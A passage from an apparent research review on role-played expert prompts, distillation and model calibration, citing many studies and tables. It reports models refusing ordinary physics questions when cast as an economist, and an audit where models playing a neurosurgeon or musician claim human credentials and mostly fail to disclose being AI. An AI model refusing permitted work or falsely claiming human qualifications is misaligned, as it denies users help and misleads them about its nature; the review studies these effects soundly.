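| Model | MMLU, default prompt | MMLU, matched role | MMLU, average of 12 roles | Judge's score, default prompt | Judge's score, matched role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
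| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

MMLU accuracy fell in every model, but expertise may not be the cause. The twelve roles included a storyteller, a safety monitor and a "compliant assistant", and average accuracy across them is within 3 points of accuracy with the matched role for all five models. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from having any role in the prompt. The researchers had also written no expert for two of MMLU's four subject groups, social sciences and miscellaneous, so the matched role there was a description of a helpful assistant. In the full results, Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy only in those two groups, although Hu and colleagues report losses in all four elsewhere in the paper.

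The judge's scores do not show a general improvement in style either. Mistral-7B's fell in all eight categories.

Hu and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B's answer to be whichever of A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability, rather than scoring the text it wrote. A model in character might write a paragraph where a scoring program expects a single letter, but with this method, unreadable replies can't explain the drop of 22 points.

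A weakness of this method is that a long description placed before the example questions could push a model towards one letter whatever the question. When Llama played the helpful assistant, its score on social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but the same description lowered its score by only 6 points in the miscellaneous group. A fixed preference for one letter, or an error in the run, would explain this better than a loss of knowledge. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, but took its answers from the text it wrote. No type of expert label made any of their models worse on more than 22% of tasks. Llama's drop is therefore weak evidence that playing an expert makes a model less knowledgeable.

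*Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), a more recent study of Qwen3 models, proposes one explanation for such mixed results: a role helps only when the model has an accurate idea of the person and their field. If that is right, stronger teachers may gain more from expert roles than these small models did. That would fit Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that larger models made better use of experts tailored to the question.

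A plain expert label probably barely raises accuracy, if at all, and a tailored one may raise it by a point or so. If accuracy doesn't rise, any confidence the student gains widens its overconfidence gap by the same amount.

### Why a judge can still prefer the expert's answers

ExpertPrompting's results, by contrast, seem to favor expert role-play. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's expert and plain answers to 500 of their instructions. GPT-4 preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the plain answer 23%. It also rated ExpertLLaMA, the student trained on the expert answers, at about 96% of ChatGPT's level on a set of 80 questions.

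A judge's preference doesn't measure accuracy, though. The expert answers were about 28% longer, which the researchers took as a possible sign of thoroughness. They put the two answers in random order so that any bias GPT-4 had toward the first answer wouldn't systematically favour the expert's, but this doesn't correct for a bias toward longer answers.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, measured accuracy instead. They selected 750 reasoning questions by hand, to avoid the errors common in such tests, and gave them to six models, including GPT-3.5. Expert descriptions raised accuracy by an average of 1%, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.21$).

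This doesn't refute ExpertPrompting's result, because an answer can read better without being more accurate. The roles also differed. One began "You simplify complicated ideas into something easy to understand", which is very different from a physicist's biography. The test may also have been insensitive, since asking the same models to think step by step brought no average gain either, though that technique had produced large gains in earlier studies.

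One of their examples shows that an orderly answer can still be wrong. The question was which of several US states where people play the fiddle comes first alphabetically. In the role of a clear explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro set out its reasoning in bullet points and chose Alaska over Alabama. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake with no role and no explanation.

To choose which role-played answers to distil, Hu and colleagues first had each model grade its own answers one at a time. Mistral-7B rated its answer as a mathematician above its plain answer in 68 of 100 cases. But in the test with Qwen3-32B as an outside judge, the same role had lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. The researchers attribute this to Mistral's preference for long, step-by-step answers. They then showed the model both answers together, and counted a win for the expert answer only if it won in both orders.

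GPT-4 was a stronger judge than Mistral-7B and compared ExpertPrompting's answers side by side, so its bias was probably smaller. But Xu and colleagues didn't check the answers against known correct ones, so it's unclear how much of the expert's advantage came from better content.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) suggests that much of the effect of expert roles is stylistic. The roles made answers sound more expert, but also made them less clear and less direct. The answers were longer and often used more terminology without a matching increase in information. Some of the extra material in role-played answers is substantive, however. For example, GPT-3.5 added forces to its description of the atom when it played a physicist. Multiple-choice tests don't measure that kind of completeness, so they may miss part of what a role adds.

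### Whose confidence the models were estimating

Evidence on confidence is scarcer. The result that seems to fit premise 6 best comes from *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, a University of Washington study by Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025). They gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o sets of ten physics, chemistry and biology questions, ranging from high-school to PhD level, and had the models answer as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. Accuracy stayed about the same in every role, but confidence was higher for the expert and lower for the layperson. The researchers conclude that expert roles can easily inflate a model's confidence.

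The prompts printed in their appendix support a narrower conclusion. To measure accuracy, they told the model it was an expert and asked it to answer. To measure confidence, they used a separate prompt that described "A" as an expert in the subject and asked how many of the ten questions A could answer correctly. The model therefore estimated an imagined expert's score rather than its own score while playing an expert.

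Expecting more from an expert is sensible. On GPQA Diamond, the people with relevant doctorates scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34% even with access to the web. The estimate looks overconfident only when compared with the accuracy of a model that has no such training. Xu, Wen and colleagues made that comparison with an "overplacement" score:

$$(\text{conf}_A - \text{acc}_A) - (\text{conf}_{\text{self}} - \text{acc}_{\text{self}})$$

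Here $\text{conf}_A$ is the score that the model predicts for A, and $\text{acc}_A$ is the model's own accuracy when told to be that kind of person. The other two terms are its prediction and accuracy without a role. Since the role hardly changes accuracy, the two accuracy terms nearly cancel, leaving $\text{conf}_A - \text{conf}_{\text{self}}$, which is how much higher a score the model predicts for A than for itself.

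Suppose a model answers 4 of 10 questions correctly with or without the expert role, and predicts a score of 5 for itself and 8 for an expert. Its overplacement score is $(8-4)-(5-4)=3$. But it might still predict 5 for itself if told to play the expert. The experiment shows that models associate expertise with high scores. A model playing an expert could draw on that association, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

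In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave each model a race, gender and age group, and this time asked about its own performance, using the wording how many questions "you can answer correctly". Accuracy again changed little. Llama and Claude became underconfident, more so in female roles than in male ones, while GPT-4o's confidence was nearly the same across roles. This is better evidence that a role can shift confidence in one's own answers, at least in some models. But the shift was downwards, and none of these roles was an expert.

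The placement of the role matters because stated confidence depends heavily on how the tester asks for it. On the PhD-level chemistry questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 0.49 when it gave an answer and a confidence figure together, but 0.16 when it estimated its score on ten questions without answering them. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for a confidence figure changed stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer did (0.913 versus 0.986 on the study's stability measure, where higher is more stable). A role may therefore have more effect in the confidence question than in the answer prompt, where it sits when a teacher writes role-played expert data.

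### Roles that leave confidence unchanged or lower it

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to shift confidence more directly. They started the prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", then asked ChatGPT to reason step by step, answer and state its confidence. The two roles produced almost the same spread of confidence. Expected calibration error was 0.274 for the confident role and 0.281 for the cautious one.

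This null result counts against the idea that any assured role makes a model state higher confidence, but it covers only one model from 2023 and two roles, both temperaments rather than professions. The model's stated confidence may also have been too high already to rise much. The models that Xiong and colleagues tested mostly gave confidence figures between 80% and 100%, and a role can add at most 5 points to a figure of 95%. A role could still make the prose more assured without changing the figure.

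*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), the closest test from that year, had models with simulated personalities judge how relevant texts were and report their confidence in those decisions. Personalities low in conscientiousness or high in neuroticism reduced overconfidence, so these roles, like the demographic ones, can lower stated confidence. None of these experiments gave a model an expert role and then compared its confidence in its own answers with its accuracy, so the most important form of premise 6 remains untested.

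There is some evidence that playing an expert does not make a model word its answers more confidently. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, expert roles encouraged more cautious language and more background, which often made advice seem both safer and more expert. An experienced doctor might well write that way too. A teacher model playing a doctor may therefore produce answers that sound more authoritative and also contain more caveats.

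Basil and colleagues found much stronger caution when the role didn't fit the question. Given an unrelated expert role, such as an economist facing a physics problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, or 42%. Its refusals typically cited a lack of relevant expertise. A real economist might be right to decline, but assigning the role didn't remove the model's knowledge of physics.

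Here the model understated its competence because of the person it was playing. The same tendency could lead it to overstate its competence when it plays a distinguished physicist and the question is about physics. If roles do shift a model's claims towards the abilities of the person described, whether the model overstates or understates its competence depends on how well the role fits the question. ExpertPrompting asked for the "most capable and suitable" expert for every instruction, so its data would contain many chances for overstatement and few refusals like Gemini's.

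## What a student model inherits from its teacher's confidence

A teacher model that sounds too sure of itself when it plays a specialist may not pass that overconfidence on to its student. The transfer view predicts that it will, because the student copies the teacher's certainty more readily than any competence behind it (premise 7). A literature search found no study that trained matched students on role-played and plain answers and compared their confidence with their accuracy.

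Only one experiment below trained students on role-played expert answers, and it measured accuracy and answer quality instead of confidence. The rest of the evidence is indirect because it comes from distillation experiments that examined confidence or hedging but whose teachers did not role-play.

### Training a model on its own expert answers

Hu and colleagues, who found lower MMLU accuracy under expert prompts, also distilled their twelve roles into the same models. Each model wrote questions suited to each role and answered them with and without the role description. The researchers kept only the role-played answers that the model preferred to its plain ones. They then removed the role description and trained a small set of added weights so that the model would give those answers to the questions alone. This is context distillation, with the same model as teacher and student.

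The full system, PRISM, includes a gate that switches off the added weights when a role is unlikely to help. The paper also tests a version without the gate, in which the added weights affect every answer. It calls this version an ablation (a version with one part removed), which implies that the ungated student learned from the same selected answers as the full system. This student is the closest thing to a direct test of role-played expert data.

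| Model | MMLU, untrained | MMLU, role in prompt | MMLU, ungated student | Judge's score, untrained | Judge's score, ungated student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 67.4% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 8.74 | 8.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 7.23 | 7.25 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 51.8% | 6.51 | 6.21 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 52.6% | 6.78 | 6.41 |

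Distilling the roles lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 4.3 points and R1-Llama-8B's by 1.3. The other three models' scores barely changed. One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, which had lost 22 points when the role was only in its prompt.

Qwen's student scored within two points of Qwen's average across all twelve role prompts in each of the four subject groups. On science subjects, Qwen scored 68.3% with the matched expert prompt and averaged 57.9% across the roles, while the student scored 59.2%. The student may have learned something like the average over roles because it never saw which role produced each answer. But Llama averaged 49.1% across the twelve roles and its student scored 68.4%, so the explanation doesn't generalise.

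If Qwen's confidence stayed the same while its accuracy fell, its overconfidence gap grew by 4.3 points, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure confidence. They also didn't train a student on the model's plain answers, so it's unclear whether the roles or the fine-tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy.

The results on harmful requests count slightly against the transfer view. Role prompts raised Qwen's refusal rate from 60.3% to 67.3% and Llama's from 52.9% to 62.0%. The ungated students refused 59.6% and 51.4% of these requests, slightly less than the untrained models. A role can therefore change a model's behaviour while it is in the prompt but have little effect after distillation. The training may have been too light to transfer the roles, and fine-tuning a whole model on 52,000 expert answers might give a different result.

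### Confident style without the facts

The idea that student models learn manner before knowledge comes largely from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, which was not playing an expert role. They took most of the training text from existing online sources: about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an earlier comparison with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

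About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They judged roughly 70% of the students' answers to be as good or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the students did no better than the models they started from, and training on more ChatGPT text didn't help.

One of their examples shows how the crowd workers could miss this. The question was how "actor-critic" algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The student's answer had the same structure, but its list included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic, which is the main difference between the two methods. A reader who didn't already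 know this would have little reason to doubt the answer.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the result to the small amount of imitation data, around a thousandth of the amount used in pretraining. That is enough to teach a format but not much of ChatGPT's knowledge. When they instead trained a student on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers resembling those in one factual test, its accuracy on that test quickly approached ChatGPT's. So students can gain competence by imitation if the training data cover the questions they will be asked.

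The study supports premise 7 for broad imitation by small models. Its evidence about confidence is informal, because the researchers describe the students' answers as confident and well structured but never asked a student how likely it was to be right. The finding makes ExpertPrompting's results harder to interpret. ExpertLLaMA was also a small model imitating a stronger one, so it and its twin trained on plain answers probably had the same weakness, and an expert role could only have added to it.

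Distillation has improved a great deal since 2023. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, started from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. That model averaged 55% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 92% on MATH500, a broader set of problems, which a small model couldn't do just by copying its teacher's tone.

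Distillation can also now use far more data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) distilled language models on up to 512 billion tokens, over 3,000 times the largest imitation set in the 2023 study, and some students predicted text better than their teachers. The claim that competence fails to transfer is therefore too strong for current methods. How much transfers depends on the amount of training and how well it covers the questions users later ask.

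### A teacher that can see the solution

In many newer methods, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt includes something extra, such as a correct solution. The student writes answers without the extra material, and the teacher scores every token of them, as in Ye and colleagues' method. *The Illusion of Certainty*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues at Salesforce (2026), examined how this affects stated confidence. Each answer ended with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85", so the student also learned from the teacher's scoring of that number.

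Let $x$ be the question, let $z$ be the material that only the teacher sees, and let $R$ be 1 if the answer is right. There are then two different chances of success:

$$\mu(x) = P(R=1 \mid x), \qquad \mu_T(x,z) = P(R=1 \mid x, z)$$

An honest student would report $\mu(x)$, and an honest teacher would report $\mu_T(x,z)$. Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about the difference.

**The student can't work out the teacher's confidence.** If $z$ contains information about whether the answer is right that $x$ lacks, no rule based on $x$ alone can reproduce $\mu_T(x,z)$. The best the student can do, judged by squared error, is to report $\mu(x)$, and some error always remains:

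$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_T(X,Z)-\mu(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X)\big] > 0$$

Suppose the teacher has notes on a question. Half the time the notes are sound and the teacher's chance of success is 90%, and half the time they are misleading and it is 30%. The best estimate for a student that never sees the notes is 60%, which is always 30 points away from the teacher's figure. But 60% is right on average, so this alone doesn't predict overconfidence.

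**The teacher's answers vary less.** Entropy, written $H$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers $A$. Extra material lowers it by $I(A;Z \mid X)$, the amount that $z$ reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question:

$$H(A \mid X,Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A;Z\mid X)$$

Zhang and colleagues argue that a student trained to match this narrower distribution will concentrate its own probability too much and then report near certainty. The equation covers only the teacher, so the claim about the student's stated confidence is plausible but needs experiments to support it.

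**Helpful material makes the target too optimistic.** Developers don't pick $z$ at random. They usually supply correct solutions or successful attempts, so the teacher is right more often than the student would be:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_T(X,Z)-\mu(X)\big] > 0$$

Suppose a student model is right 40% of the time on its own, and the same model, acting as the teacher, is right 95% of the time when given the solution. Confidence of 95% is accurate for the teacher but 55 points too high for the student. This mismatch is the main explanation for overconfidence.

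### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

The Salesforce team tested SDFT, in which the teacher sees a demonstration from the dataset, and SDPO, in which it sees a successful attempt that the model itself produced during training. The tasks were answering science questions and choosing the right software tool for a request.

| Model and task | Training | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
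|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | None | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 |
| | SDFT | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 |
| | SDPO | 93.5% | 80.6% | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | None | 97.1% | 64.7% | 32.4 |
| | SDFT | 99.6% | 67.6% | 32.0 |
| | SDPO | 97.3% | 66.2% | 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | None | 83.1% | 33.8% | 49.3 |
| | SDFT | 88.2% | 45.2% | 43.0 |
| | SDPO | 94.9% | 63.0% | 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | None | 91.1% | 54.4% | 36.7 |
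| | SDFT | 98.1% | 67.6% | 30.5 |
| | SDPO | 98.5% | 68.0% | 30.5 |

Distillation raised stated confidence in all eight comparisons with the untrained models, but it raised accuracy more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank each time, sometimes by less than a point. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT added 7.5 points of confidence and 18.1 points of accuracy, which cut the gap by 10.6 points. These comparisons don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that distillation made overconfidence worse and widened the gap.

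These students inherited more competence than confidence, which is a problem for premise 7 as a general rule. However, they had little room to become more confident.

The size of the gap also doesn't show whether a model's confidence helps a user tell its right answers from its wrong ones. One measure of this is how often a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as failures. For Qwen3-8B on the tool task, SDFT lowered this from 0.396 to 0.085, because the model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. A user learns almost nothing from that student's confidence, even though its average gap is slightly smaller than before. But for Olmo on the same task, SDFT raised the measure from 0.351 to 0.503.

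The experiments also included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards successful answers and has no teacher with extra material. If the teacher's extra material were the main cause of overconfidence, models trained with GRPO should be better calibrated than the SDPO students, but their expected calibration error was higher in three of the four comparisons (for example, 0.353 against 0.286 for Olmo on science). This fits better with the view that overconfidence comes mainly from other causes, because the models were badly overconfident before distillation and stayed so under a method that didn't involve imitating a teacher.

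Accuracy gains depend on how closely the test resembles the training. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions in the collection used for such experiments fall into only six types, with training and test questions drawn from the same set. When the Salesforce team trained Qwen3-8B on tools and tested it on chemistry, its accuracy was 36.7%, far below the 49.1% it reached after training on science with SDFT. Its calibration error was 0.599, compared with 0.587 before training. The team calls this a collapse, but it is fairer to say that the student became somewhat more accurate on unfamiliar questions and remained about as badly calibrated as before.

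### What the teacher sees and how much it hedges

Kim and colleagues measured something closer to an expert's assured prose by counting ten words that reasoning models use when they are unsure or checking themselves, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". They gave one model 100 hard mathematics problems and varied how much of the solution the prompt included.

| In the prompt | Score | Average length (tokens) | Hedging words | Hedging words per 1,000 tokens |
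|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Short solution, without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the model wrote much shorter answers and hedged about a third as often per thousand tokens. The short solution, in the second row, is more relevant to expert roles. It raised the score from 0.30 to 0.78, but the model still hedged in its reasoning almost as often as it did with no help.

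The researchers then trained two students from the same starting model, each on 800 correct answers. The model wrote one set of answers working alone and the other with the full solution in view. Neither student saw the full solutions. The student trained on the first set scored within 4 points of the original model on all four mathematics tests. The student trained on the second set fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on the 2024 AIME, and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500.

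This experiment is close to the design needed to test expert roles, because it compared two matched students whose teachers differed only in their prompts. It shows that correct, confident answers can harm a student when the teacher's confidence came from material the student can't see. The second student's training answers also averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the first student's, so part of the harm may have come from learning to reason less, in addition to learning to doubt less.

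Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of hedging in two further experiments. When Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during reinforcement learning, performance fell, though by less than it did under distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports training four models on 800 of their own reasoning traces with the expressions of doubt suppressed. All four did worse on the 2024 AIME. The strongest model's score fell from 50% to 30%, and the others lost between 6.6 and 13.4 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so 6.6 points is two problems, and the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

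These traces sounded surer but contained no hidden information, which makes them a better analogy for an expert role than a worked solution is. They suggest that an assured manner could widen a student's overconfidence gap by lowering its accuracy, even if the confidence it states doesn't change. The effect probably matters most for models that reason at length and correct themselves, because a short answer about, for example, the structure of an atom has less self-correction to lose. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* found that some expert roles make answers more cautious, which would work in the opposite direction.

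### Whether a job title counts as extra evidence

Like a correct solution, the line "You are a neurosurgeon" is something the teacher sees and the student doesn't. Someone who holds the transfer view might therefore apply the three propositions to that line, but the propositions don't fit a job title well.

The optimism proposition applies only when the extra material makes the teacher right more often. A plain expert label barely does that, and a tailored one may add about a point of accuracy. The teacher's honest confidence is therefore nearly the same with or without the role, and the proposition predicts a bias of about a point at most. ExpertPrompting's longer identities don't change this much, because GPT-3.5 wrote them itself and couldn't add new facts.

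The entropy proposition, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. Any prompt that changes the wording of an answer narrows the range of likely answers. An instruction to reply in French would do this, but it wouldn't show that the model had become more confident in its facts. An expert role could likewise narrow a model's vocabulary and format without changing its confidence that the answer is right.

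So the propositions show neither that a job title makes students overconfident nor that it is safe. A teacher that has the solution has good reason to be certain, and the problem arises when a student without the solution copies that certainty. If a job title alone made a teacher sound surer, its certainty would be unjustified from the start, and the mathematics above wouldn't be needed to explain how a student could copy it. That possibility depends on premise 6, which no experiment has tested properly.

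The analogy is much stronger for role-played data that contains real evidence, as in some of the best-known projects. HuatuoGPT's role-played doctor had a real diagnosis in its prompt, and MiST's cybersecurity expert had vetted documents. In both cases the teacher had information that the student would have to do without, as in Salesforce's experiments. This is a problem for the usefulness view, which relies on known diagnoses and source documents to keep the content right (premise 2). The same material can justify firm answers from the teacher that the student doesn't have the evidence to give.

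A developer could fairly reply that, on questions the documents cover, the student also learns from the documents, since their facts appear in the training answers. HuatuoGPT's "non-doctor friend" is also slight evidence against the worry, since that student rarely settled on a diagnosis even though its role-played teacher had been given one.

### Copying a stronger model and copying one's own role-play

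The effect of a role is easy to confuse with the effect of imitating a better model. Suppose a large teacher gets 80% of a set of questions right and states 85% confidence on average. A small student trained on its answers gets 50% right but also states 85% confidence. The student is 35 points overconfident, although the teacher was only 5 points overconfident and played no role. If the teacher had played an expert and stated 90%, the student would be 40 points overconfident, but the role would account for only 5 of those points.

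Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is trained on its own role-played answers. It gets 60% of the questions right with or without a role, but it states 70% confidence when it answers plainly and 80% when it plays an expert. Training then teaches it to answer plain questions as it did in the role. It still gets 60% right but now states 80% confidence, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy doubles from 10 to 20 points. The role accounts for the whole increase, since the student would have had no extra confidence to inherit if the role had left stated confidence at 70%.

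In ExpertPrompting and HuatuoGPT, as in the first example, stronger models (GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT) taught weaker ones. Hu and colleagues' students learned from their own answers, as in the second. Self-copying is better for isolating the effect of a role, because training a model on its own plain answers should change it little. Kim and colleagues' results for a student trained on unaided answers support this expectation.

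Repeated self-copying carries another risk. In most of their experiments, Kim and colleagues kept the teacher fixed at the original model. When they let the teacher slowly update along with the student, answers became even shorter and performance fell further. They describe a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a teacher that gives even more confident answers. Their teacher had correct solutions in its prompt, so a teacher given an expert role instead might not start such a loop. But a developer who repeatedly distils an expert role into a model would also have a teacher that changes along with the student.

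### How closely confidence follows the training target

Some of the clearest evidence on inheritance comes from studies that gave student models different confidence targets. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach an 86-million-parameter model on algebra problems with five answer options. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its preferred option, so their results concern internal probabilities, not stated confidence.

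The teacher was 74.5% confident on average and right 44.7% of the time. After ordinary distillation, the student was 48% confident and right 26.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Measured above that level, the student kept about half of the teacher's confidence and about a quarter of its accuracy. Premise 7 predicts this pattern, which appeared here without any role.

The student may have been too small for the task, because training it on the correct answers alone produced only 29.3% accuracy. Brown and Russell's second student, which was the same size, is therefore more informative. They first trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activity, to pick the right option. The probe was 52% confident and about 50% accurate. The second student learned from the probe and was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. That is a gap of 6 points, compared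 with 21 after ordinary distillation. The two students' accuracy differed by less than 3 points, so most of the improvement came from copying better-calibrated probabilities.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result for stated confidence. Its three students had the same starting model and procedure for selecting training answers, and differed only in the confidence figure attached to each answer. The first was trained on a probe's estimate, the second on how often the model had reached the same answer in repeated attempts, and the third on the confidence the original model had stated. The third student reproduced the original model's stated confidence, including where it differed most from the probe's estimate. The students' confidence still followed their training targets on questions outside the training domain.

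So a student would probably learn inflated figures if expert answers contained them, but these experiments can't show how confident prose alone would affect the student.

A student doesn't always match its teacher closely, either. Busbridge and colleagues found that as teachers improved, the gap between their probabilities and their students' grew, and past a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) describes how distillation itself can distort a student's uncertainty, so that it differs from the teacher's. These distortions could weaken or strengthen inherited overconfidence.

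Passing on good calibration takes as much care as passing on good answers. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that students of well-calibrated teachers had lower calibration error when the test data differed from the training data. But Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a student can match its teacher's scores without matching the rest of its behaviour, and can keep the teacher's answer style without holding back when the teacher would. This would be especially harmful in an expert role, because a good specialist's caution is part of what makes their confident answers trustworthy. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, regard the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents as largely untested.

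Overconfidence in a student trained on a role-played expert's answers would not be enough to show that the role caused it. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training consistently raised the models' confidence in their answers, with limited change in accuracy. This effect seems to come mostly from the trained weights rather than the chat format. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested post-trained models on 22,267 questions with the chat format removed, and they still made between 4.1 and 13.7 times as many confident errors as the pretrained versions. Mistral-7B made 864 after post-training, compared with 63 for its pretrained version. A student trained on answers given without the role would probably become more confident too, so only the difference between the two students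 could be attributed to the role.

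## Whether models claim credentials they do not have

A language model has no medical licence, degree or years in practice, so if it claims to have any of these, the claim is false unless the listener knows that the model is playing a role. That makes credential claims easier to check than overconfidence, which shows up only across many answers. The transfer view predicts that a student trained on role-played expert data will sometimes make such claims without being given a role. The evidence on this is indirect, coming from finished models with roles in their prompts, a lawsuit over one such role, and experiments on readers. None of it involved training a student on role-played answers.

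### Asking sixteen models where their expertise comes from

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, audited sixteen open-weight models from seven developers, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Four prompts each gave the model a human career: "a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centers", a financial adviser who had helped hundreds of clients, a restaurant owner who had built the business from scratch, and a classical musician who had toured internationally. Two neutral conditions used an empty prompt and a prompt describing a helpful, harmless and honest AI assistant.

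In each conversation, Diep asked the model the same four questions in the same order. The first was "How did you acquire your knowledge and expertise?" The next two were about where the model's ability to reason came from and what its limitations were. The last was about how it knew that its explanations of itself described what was really happening in its cognition. No question directly addressed whether the model was an AI. Diep ran 50 conversations for each model under each condition, which gave $16 \times 6 \times 50 \times 4 = 19{,}200$ responses.

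Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each response contained an AI disclosure, which could be a statement such as "I am an AI", a reference to training data, or a denial of having human experiences. It found disclosures in 99.8% to 99.9% of responses under the neutral conditions and in 36.2% under the professional roles.

The rates below for the second, third and fourth questions come from adding up the changes Diep reports between questions, so they may be slightly off because of rounding.

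| Condition | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Empty prompt | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 35.4% | 64.3% | 60.8% | 80.0% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 39.7% | 40.3% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 26.5% |
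| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 26.3% | 29.2% | 36.8% | 24.0% |

The 36.2% average overstates how forthcoming the models were at the start of a conversation. The four professional roles averaged only about 10% on the first question, which is the closest of the four questions to what a patient might ask a doctor. The last question mentions the model's "cognition", which may prompt it to talk about itself as a machine. The questions always came in the same order, so Diep can't separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of its position.

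The financial adviser disclosed far more often than the neurosurgeon, by 55 to 69 percentage points in some models. The gap may owe more to the wording of the prompts than to the professions. The adviser's prompt was the vaguest of the four about the person's past. A chatbot could almost truthfully claim to have helped hundreds of people plan investments, but not to have operated at top medical centres, toured with an orchestra or built a restaurant. Diep tried only one wording for each profession, so the audit can't show whether the neurosurgeon would have disclosed more with a vaguer prompt.

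In one of the conversations that Diep prints in full, the model playing a neurosurgeon describes medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The share of responses with a false credential claim could be lower or higher than the 63.8% that did not disclose being an AI. It could be lower because the judge would also count a response as non-disclosing if it avoided mentioning AI but claimed no qualifications. It could be higher because the judge's instructions gave priority to disclosure, so a response in which the model mentioned its training data and then described a career in surgery counted as disclosing.

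### How reliable the judge was

To check the judge, Diep labelled 200 responses by hand without seeing its classifications. Diep later replaced the responses of two models, corrected the judge's instructions and had it classify everything again, which is why earlier versions of the paper give different figures. Of the 200 labelled responses, 177 were unchanged. The judge's classifications matched Diep's labels on 168 of these, or 94.9%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.90.

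In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge found a disclosure where Diep had not. Errors in that direction matter most when real disclosures are rare. From the original 200 labels, Diep estimated that the judge wrongly credits about 9.0% of the responses that do not disclose (the false positive rate, FPR) and misses about 2.6% of those that do (the false negative rate, FNR). If $q$ is the observed disclosure rate, the corrected rate is

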